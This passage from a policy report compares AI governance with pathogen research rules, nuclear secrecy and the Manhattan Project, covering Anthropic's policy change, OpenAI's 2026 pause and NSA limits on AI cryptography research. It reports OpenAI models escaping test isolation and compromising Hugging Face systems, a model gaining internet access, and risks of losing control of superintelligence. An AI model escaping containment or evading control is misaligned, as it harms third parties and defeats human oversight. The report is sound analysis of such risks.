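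The levels also differ more fundamentally in purpose. A biosafety level-4 laboratory is designed to keep Ebola inside. Anthropic's levels cover the sale of a product as well as laboratory work, and the company sold the public access to Claude Opus 4 under level 3. Biosafety rules give no guidance on how to sell a hazard safely, so the rules for medicines are a more natural model for that.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

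Anthropic said that under the original policy, the levels would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became more capable faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026 in version 3.0 of the policy, which relies on a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some outside review.

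One reason Anthropic gave for narrowing its safety pledge was that the thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Another was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's fuller argument that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

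That argument may be right, but only if Anthropic's protections are better than its rivals' and its continuing to compete makes those rivals safer. Anthropic is poorly placed to judge either question impartially. Critics saw the change as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some now thought no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

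Defenders of risky virus research have made the same argument for years, that if a careful laboratory gives up a dangerous project, a careless one abroad may take it on. The argument doesn't change the precautions their own laboratories must take. A US laboratory that wants to work on Ebola has to register with the federal government, submit to inspections and satisfy officials that its containment is adequate. If it can't, the work doesn't happen, whatever its rivals are doing. Anthropic copied the graded levels but had no outside authority to hold it to them, and it did not keep to them when doing so would have required the greatest sacrifice.

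Legislators have since provided some of that authority. GovAI notes that company policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the EU. But California's law largely requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers can rewrite the framework if they publish their reasons, so the law would not have stopped the February change.

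### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

US policy on experiments that enhance pathogens has changed direction several times. In October 2014, after a run of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House halted new funding for experiments likely to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review, which covered only a handful of projects in the following years. A broader policy, for which universities had already prepared, was due to start on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

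The White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months after its deadline. The policy bars federal funding for work that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. Work that only might produce such an outcome goes to a single independent review body, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance. The 2025 order's suspension of funding for borderline work stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body is running.

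The closest AI equivalent to reviewing a virus experiment is a test for dangerous capabilities, in which a developer or an outside group checks whether a model can do things like break into computers or help someone make a weapon. The main difference is timing, because the test requires a model that already exists, while reviewers look at a virologist's proposal before the experiment. They can do that because most biology never comes close to producing any of the seven outcomes. But the purpose of every frontier training run is to make a model more capable, and a model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at finding security flaws in it. A rule against enhancement would therefore amount to a ban on frontier training, which some people want but should argue for directly.

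The pathogen policy also has a rule for unexpected results, which suits AI much better. If an experiment that looked safe turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to report it can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. An AI developer could face the same duty to stop and report when a test finds a capability above an agreed level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly proposes that developers should have to document their safety case before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI admits that it will struggle to make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

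Enforcement would be harder for AI. The US government controls this kind of biology mostly through grants. The policy only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal money to set up equivalent oversight, and according to a footnote, stopping all dangerous work will take new legislation. That gap is tolerable in virology because so much of the research depends on public money. Frontier AI developers are funded by investors and customers, so similar rules would leave out nearly the whole field.

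Research that uses AI to design viruses also falls partly outside the policy. The rules apply once someone plans to make a computer-designed organism, but they do not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person officially listed as a concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor AI in this area without banning its use in hazardous projects.

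Testing AI models can itself be hazardous, as it is in virology, where opponents of gain-of-function work complain that scientists create a danger in order to study it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests with some safeguards reduced so that it could measure what its models could do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face. The case for testing is still stronger in AI than in virology, because a scientist who makes a more contagious flu virus creates a new danger, while a developer who tests a model finds capabilities that it already has and that would otherwise stay unknown. The July incident is a reason to contain such tests better.

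The pathogen review body's independence is also worth borrowing. The government must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work is harmless. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes letting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. This is a real step, but the programme is OpenAI's own. The US government also has a voluntary review process for frontier models. In August, companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would see their models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

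### OpenAI's pause in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It was the company's second pause in three months. According to The Korea Herald, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI then restarted training without internet access.

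A well-run laboratory would do much the same after an accident, but a regulator can also order it to stop and decide when it restarts. In July 2019 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ordered the Army's main infectious disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to stop work on the most dangerous germs. One reason was a fault in how the laboratory decontaminated its waste water, though nobody had found a leak outside. The CDC allowed some work to restart in November and the rest the following March. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, what counted as a repair and when to start again, and the process took eleven days. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found separate weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reported in October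 that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

The pause is some evidence that a company can stop alone, but it is weak evidence that a company would keep a promise like the one Anthropic abandoned. OpenAI had a specific fault that its engineers could fix in under two weeks. Anthropic had promised to stop for as long as it took to develop safeguards that might not exist yet, which could have meant months or years. OpenAI said even its short pause hurt it competitively. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for shared safety standards, partly because a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind.

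Health agencies can impose a long pause because they have the legal authority to apply it to every laboratory at once. Nobody in Washington was offering to do that for AI. During OpenAI's pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Sharing samples, vaccines and AI tools

When a new virus appears in one country, the rest of the world needs samples of it. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories, complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The protest later led states to agree on special terms for flu.

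The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which states adopted in May 2025, tries to turn this into a general bargain. Countries would share pathogens and genetic data quickly, and companies that used them would give fair access to the resulting products, as Policy Circle explains. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. States had meant to finish an annex setting out the details by the World Health Assembly of May 2026, but the Assembly agreed that negotiators needed more time, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. The agreement cannot open for signature until states adopt the annex. The United States, home to several of the biggest vaccine makers and most of the leading AI developers, left the negotiations in 2025 and the WHO itself in January 2026.

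Countries without a frontier developer would have little to trade in an AI version of this bargain, because they have no equivalent of a virus sample to withhold. The company that creates the hazard usually also has the best tools against it. A government whose networks were attacked by AI agents would have useful records, which it might trade for early warning of the next attack, but one victim's records are rarely as indispensable as the first samples of a new virus. Poorer countries would mostly have to rely on goodwill, or on a wider deal that includes something else the AI powers want.

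Software fixes are easier to share than vaccines in one respect, because they cost almost nothing to copy, while a factory can make only so many doses. Nobody needs to reserve a fifth of the supply. In October 2026, OpenAI proposed that governments and companies give the people who defend computer systems access to advanced AI before attackers can get it. The company called the present a "defender's window". Each such window lasts about half a year, going by Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber capabilities.

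Sharing models that find security holes is riskier than sharing the fixes. A vaccine is very hard to turn into a weapon, but a model that finds security holes for a hospital will also find them for a criminal. Developers therefore have to limit access to users they trust or weaken the model before releasing it. Anthropic did the latter in June 2026, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model.

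Getting fixes to users may be the bigger obstacle, as distribution often is with vaccines. While testing its defences that autumn, OpenAI found a flaw in a widely used data compression tool. The tool's developers had corrected the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version, so the fix had existed for months without reaching most users. A small hospital or water company with nobody to install updates would gain much more from a paid technician than from privileged access to a frontier model.

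## What happens when weapons secrecy is applied to AI research?

Health agencies generally want news of a hazard to spread quickly, but the physicists who first worried about an atomic bomb wanted to keep their research secret. After the war, Congress made that secrecy law. In the autumn of 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and helps protect America's own, reportedly asked AI companies to stop a line of research for much the same reason.

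### Szilárd's campaign for silence

In 1933 Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, realised that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, the reaction would multiply and could give off enormous energy. He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium, and the obvious next step was to count the neutrons released. Szilárd, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris in February 1939 and asked him to consider keeping such results private.

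Joliot's group published anyway, in March and April. In the second paper, they estimated that each split released about 3.5 neutrons, which was too high but enough to suggest that a chain reaction was possible. Also in April, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German government about uranium. Szilárd had persuaded Enrico Fermi and other colleagues in New York to delay publishing, but after the Paris papers they saw little left to protect and published too.

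Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and would therefore suit a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite in 1941, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them. American journals had meanwhile begun sending uranium papers to a committee of scientists, which kept many of them out of print until after the war. But in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

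In a study that Hatz reviews, Katja Grace rates Szilárd's success as limited or ambiguous at best. She thinks his efforts probably helped bring about the later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work.

### Secret from birth

Under the "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, restricted data included information about using fissile material to generate power as well as information about bombs. The act also required US officials to stop sharing such information with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

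Congress found this secrecy hard to combine with a nuclear industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licence and let the government share some restricted data with cleared company staff and allies. The Act still treated such information as secret from the moment it was created.

The government tested that principle in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants. A federal judge blocked the article in March, fearing that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. While the magazine appealed, a researcher found a report with sensitive weapons data on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.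 In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from an amateur bomb historian containing similar information to the article. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article. No higher court has ruled on whether the government can silence someone who works out a nuclear secret alone.

The lawsuit also told every reader that Morland was roughly right. Without it, a foreign weapons designer might have dismissed his article as guesswork.

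An AI version of restricted data would often affect people like Morland. Few people have an innocent reason to design a warhead, so it is fairly clear what the nuclear category covers. In AI research, a graduate student with no interest in codes may discover a technique that makes a model better at proving theorems, and the same technique may also make it better at breaking codes.

### The leaks from Los Alamos

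The Army built the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory on a remote mesa at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where it guarded the site and censored mail. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted scientists to know only what their own tasks required, but Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held regular talks for the scientific staff because the problems involved more than one group. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, had already separately passed on important parts of the design. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American one.

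Toby Ord, another writer Hatz reviews, concludes from the spying that an AI project with security as tight as Los Alamos's would still leak its key ideas, so rivals would stay close behind. He therefore rejects plans to leave safety work until just before a developer reaches powerful AI, because the developer would have very little time to do it.

Historians often estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union only a year or two, because it still had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. Someone who steals an AI training method similarly has a design but lacks the thousands of chips needed to use it. Stealing a model's weights, however, gives the thief the finished product. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a developer can keep its ideas secret for long, but guarding the weights can still be worthwhile.

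### The dispute over the bird flu papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin sent papers to *Science* and *Nature* describing how they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board asked the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the methods and the list of mutations, though it had no power to order this. In January, flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments, but it lasted about a year.

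Officials meant to give the missing details to people with a good reason to see them, such as laboratories tracking bird flu in Asia, but couldn't work out how. Somebody would have had to choose the recipients in dozens of countries and stop them from passing the details on, and US law offered little between open publication and full classification. A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting to support publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to apply for an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, and he applied under protest. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

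The dispute allowed some months for discussion. But the compromise most people would have liked, telling only the defenders, failed because no office existed to run it. Anyone who wants that compromise for AI should probably set up such an office before the next alarming result.

### What secrecy would cost AI research, and what it could protect

Mathematical secrets used to last for years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at Britain's code-breaking agency, devised an encryption method that the agency kept secret. Three academics at MIT published the same method in 1977. In 1974 IBM researchers found a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret after talking to the NSA, which already knew about it. Academics did not publish it until about 1990. AI developers have much less time before someone else finds the same result, because several of them have similarly capable models that they can apply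 to the same problem. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so many more people will soon be able to try.

Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether a result is right. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that if an attack recovers a key in a few hours, anyone can check it by running the code. A method that makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to judge. A computer-checked proof helps, but a human expert often still has to check that the theorem means what its authors think it means. If only cleared staff may see the work, fewer experts will be able to check it.

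The same problem affects claims that a model is safe, since a company can easily overlook faults in its own tests. People who run computer systems also often need the same facts an attacker would want. A hospital, for example, cannot fix a security flaw that nobody will describe to it. In August 2026, technology companies argued in an open letter that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix such flaws (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some of those companies sell these tools, but they are right that a ban on finding flaws would also slow the people who fix them.

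Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in Hatz's summary, add that secrecy can badly damage both an organisation's ability to deliberate and the trust that cooperation needs. The Manhattan Project offers examples of both. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about it until he became president in April 1945, less than four months before the first bomb fell on Japan. That July he told Stalin, then his ally, only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, so the secrecy damaged trust without hiding the bomb from him.

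The case for secrecy starts with losses that can't be undone, such as the theft of a model's weights. Publishing a working attack on a system that people still use also lets criminals exploit it before everyone has replaced the system. Openness makes cryptography stronger over decades, but a bank that needs two years to change its systems could be attacked in the meantime.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

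Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. One common type uses elliptic curves. Quantum computers may one day solve some of these problems, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved "post-quantum" methods based on different mathematics.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks about AI and encryption began in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told US officials that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

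Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November, according to a New York Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026). The site labels the story a rumour because it rests on unnamed sources. If the dates are right, a second company had most of the secret result about a month after the first.

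By then, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA had asked the two companies to stop the work and confine anything further to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), adds that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and that Google's research had almost stopped in November. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources. On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

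The government made its first public statements on 2 December, in two notices that were hard to reconcile. In one, the NSA alone called the companies' discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's 2026 article *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*). In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was. The price of Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove who authorised a payment, fell sharply.

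In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings. They did not name any algorithm, and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

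Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, had published the article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* in Fortune the day before (Goldwasser, 2026). She welcomes coordination between companies, security agencies and academics, and accepts that people may need time to fix systems before they hear the details of a flaw. But she distinguishes being careful about disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

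The joint statement cites her with approval, including her view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That view is awkward to endorse if both companies had paused their own research. The next day, OpenAI's Sam Altman was more accommodating towards the government. In a podcast quoted by Geo News, he called encryption "a little bit of special case" and thought the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

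Goldwasser's distinction holds up well here. Withholding the method does fairly little harm, because defenders already know the remedy and can move to post-quantum standards without learning how the attack works. They would still benefit from knowing which systems to move first, because an organisation with two overworked technicians cannot replace everything at once.

Stopping further research is harder to defend. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If that lag applies to cryptography too, a Chinese laboratory could repeat Anthropic's October finding by January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones earlier, but many organisations will surely be slower. Rivals also now know there is something to find,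 as Flyorov did in 1942. A pause leaves fewer discoveries for a spy to steal, but defenders also learn less about what an attacker might find next.

### The NSA's earlier attempt

The NSA had tried to restrain outside cryptographers before. In July 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that papers planned for a conference might break weapons export law. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented two students' papers himself to spare the students the legal risk. The following year the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one by George Davida, a Wisconsin professor. It lifted both orders after an outcry.

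Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In 1981, a panel set up by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, who sat on the panel, dissented. Some researchers took part during the 1980s, and the NSA seldom objected. The arrangement faded away. But in 1989 the agency persuaded Xerox to hold back a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's two students from 1977. Someone passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it online.

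By the end of the 1990s, the US government had come to support open research in cryptography. It held a public contest for a new standard cipher, invited cryptographers worldwide to look for weaknesses in the entries, and in 2000 chose a design by two Belgians. The NSA later approved that cipher for protecting top-secret information.

The 1977 precedent counts against review by a spy agency, but the NSA had a better reason to ask for delay in 2026. In 1977 it was mainly worried that academics would publish strong ciphers, which foreigners could use to hide their messages. In 2026 it was worried about attacks on ciphers that millions of people rely on. Its task was also easier in 2026, because the most capable American models belonged to a few companies that wanted to stay on good terms with the US government.

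According to Reuters, the NSA has since drafted rules that go further than Inman's. They could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency see any important finding first. It was unclear whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes him as saying that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots", a reference to the NSA's double role in attack and defense. If the agency saw findings first, it could use a flaw to spy on others before anyone fixed it. A deadline for telling the public would reduce that temptation.

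### Weights, flaws and whole fields

"Secrecy" can mean guarding a model's weights, delaying disclosure of a flaw's details, or classifying a field of research. An argument for one is often a poor argument for the others.

Guarding model weights is the easiest form of secrecy to justify, because outside researchers can still test a model on its owner's machines and the company's staff can still publish their ideas. A developer can also limit who uses the most dangerous abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but at first restrict the strongest cybersecurity functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Neither measure prevents a rival from training a similar model, so at best they delay the spread of these abilities.

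Delaying publication of a flaw's details makes sense when people are using the flawed system and can replace it. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its Mythos Preview model helped find, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher from the public contest. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in use, so there was little reason to wait. The December findings did affect systems in use, and the companies reasonably withheld the details, but they gave no date or condition for releasing them. If they never set one, the delay will become permanent secrecy without anyone having argued for it. They could promise to publish once the most important systems have switched to a replacement, and let a few independent cryptographers check the results in the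 meantime.

Classifying a field restricts researchers before they have found anything. With nuclear weapons, the government could accept leaks and independent discoveries because a would-be bomb maker still needed fissile material. A mathematical attack, however, may take a lot of compute to discover but much less to use once someone has written it down. Classification would also exclude many of the people best able to judge the work, since American AI companies employ experts from all over the world. A Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to read their own research.

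## Is the Manhattan Project a sound model for building advanced AI?

People who want a Manhattan Project for AI usually admire the original's speed more than its secrecy. The US Army took over the work in the summer of 1942, and scientists tested the first bomb in July 1945. That speed depended on several conditions, and AI in 2026 meets only some of them.

### What the Manhattan Project relied on

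Money was probably the least unusual condition. In its most expensive year, the project took about 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). Although this was a lot for one weapon, it was a small part of the cost of the war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 prices, compared with about $3.3 trillion for the entire US war effort.

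Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime science for President Roosevelt, guessed that the atomic bomb would cost $400 million. It cost five times that, as the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in FAS's *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*. About 80% of the money went to the fissile-material plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only 4% to Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked.

The engineers could build on that scale because they knew what they were building. Physicists had understood the basics of fission since 1939 and could estimate how much material a bomb would need. Much about how to make one was still uncertain. Nobody knew which way of enriching uranium would work best, so Groves ended up paying for three, and in 1944 Los Alamos had to abandon its simplest design for a plutonium bomb. But a single test in the desert would show whether they had made a bomb.

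The government was also the project's only customer. Companies such as DuPont built and ran the plants under contract, but the government owned the plants and took everything they made. Secrecy limited congressional oversight and hid the rising costs. Bush warned Roosevelt that defending the budget before a committee would ruin the secrecy, so the early money came from the president's discretionary funds, and officials turned away congressmen who tried to audit the work. The secrecy was less effective against Soviet spies, who still obtained information about the bomb.

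### How AI compares

AI developers already have more money than a new Manhattan Project would bring them. At 0.4% of GDP, such a project would provide about $120 billion a year in today's US economy of roughly $30 trillion. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital projects, much of it on data centres for AI. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, notes that companies outspend the government on computing by so much that officials may do better to coordinate than to lead.

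A government could, however, concentrate the companies' resources. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a national project could carry out a training run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, a scale Epoch had previously considered for the end of the decade. That is about 14,000 times its estimate for GPT-4. The annual cost, as a share of the economy, would be lower than NASA's during the Apollo programme. The date now looks too early, since nobody has started such a project, but a state could still help to build the huge industrial plants that account for most of the cost of frontier AI, as they did for the bomb.

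But nobody can calculate in advance what a model trained with that much computing power could do, and there is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. It also mentions writers who think general intelligence has already arrived. So the managers of a crash programme would struggle to tell whether they had finished or were late.

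A similar project for AI would also have to take chips from existing users. In 1942, hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project wanted enriched uranium. AI chips serve banks, hospitals, software firms and many people who write emails with AI, all of whom would be affected if the government moved the chips to a single training run.

### From the 2024 recommendation to the Genesis Mission

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, as quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). Its plan to contract with private companies resembles the original project, which contracted with DuPont, more than the popular image of physicists at Los Alamos suggests. Unlike in the Manhattan Project, the government would not be the only customer and might not own the technology.

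President Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, called for a "Manhattan Project 2" to keep America ahead in AI and revive nuclear power, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*. The White House (2025) called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" in the November 2025 executive order that created the Genesis Mission.

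The Genesis Mission is a programme led by the Department of Energy for using AI in science. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In July 2026 the government announced commitments of more than $5 billion from over 15 agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists work on childhood cancer, the electricity grid, 150 petabytes of space data, and faster design and testing of nuclear weapon components. By October there were 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes the latest 12 large awards, which total $159 million and include work on a computer simulation of a fusion device and a much bigger database of RNA structures.

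By this report's definition, Genesis is not a crash programme. It is spread across hundreds of projects, and none of the announced projects is meant to build a more general AI before China does. IFP points out that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26", which is the number of challenges the Department of Energy first set for Genesis. IFP also notes that most of Genesis's early money came from existing budgets. Even if agencies spent the entire $5 billion in one year, that would be less than 0.02% of GDP.

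Congress has not treated the Genesis Mission as an emergency, and the mission has had funding trouble that Leslie Groves did not have when he ran the Manhattan Project. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office at the Energy Department, and that a Senate draft in November capped Genesis work at about $468 million. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to models. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that funding limits what it can do. He has also had to deny reports that his office is diverting other research money to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In April, Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*,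 reported that the agencies leading the work faced significant budget cuts.

Most of Genesis could go ahead without being called a Manhattan Project. The name does nothing for cancer research, and it may help persuade the Chinese government that the United States is racing to build superintelligence.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of Oxford, wrote their paper to rebut people who do want that race. One is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays argued that the United States must reach superintelligence first. Another is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who that year called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the racers' assumptions, which the paper doesn't dispute, should fear racing.

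The racers assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. It could do so only if its abilities grew so fast that no rival could catch up and it let its owner escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by finding every enemy submarine. The racers also assume that states are rational, know what is at stake and care most about survival. A state would have no reason to race without both the prospect of a decisive advantage and a rival that understood the stakes.

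On these assumptions, the first danger is war. China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories while it still could. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons it might not. China might not understand the stakes, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States might try to keep the project secret, but it would be too big to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to be careful. China could also erase the American lead by stealing the research, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

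A race to build superintelligence would probably provoke rival projects well before it provoked a war, because governments can take a threat seriously without being convinced of it. If Beijing thought there was a one-in-five chance that superintelligence would be decisive, that could easily justify an expensive project of its own without justifying an attack on a nuclear-armed country. Rendall and colleagues, drawing on work at the RAND Corporation, also find it hard to imagine either power going to war over activity that looks harmless, though they think the risk would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The nuclear record is similar. Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project and responded by building a bomb, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't do it.

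The second danger is that the winner loses control of the AI it has built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that an AI able to defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and that progress rapid enough to give a decisive advantage would leave little time to develop controls. This is the best step in the argument because it doesn't depend on guessing what Beijing would do.

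Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project, later said he would have accepted a risk of no more than about three in a million. The physicists were able to calculate the risk, and the result was reassuring. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, so a government rushing to build it would have to rely on opinion.

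The third danger is that the few people in charge of an AI that could defeat foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. A race would have put them in that position quickly and in secret. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. This isn't inevitable, since presidents have controlled nuclear weapons for eighty years without using them to seize power. But an AI, unlike a warhead, might be able to run a police force or a ministry.

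### If the rival will not stop

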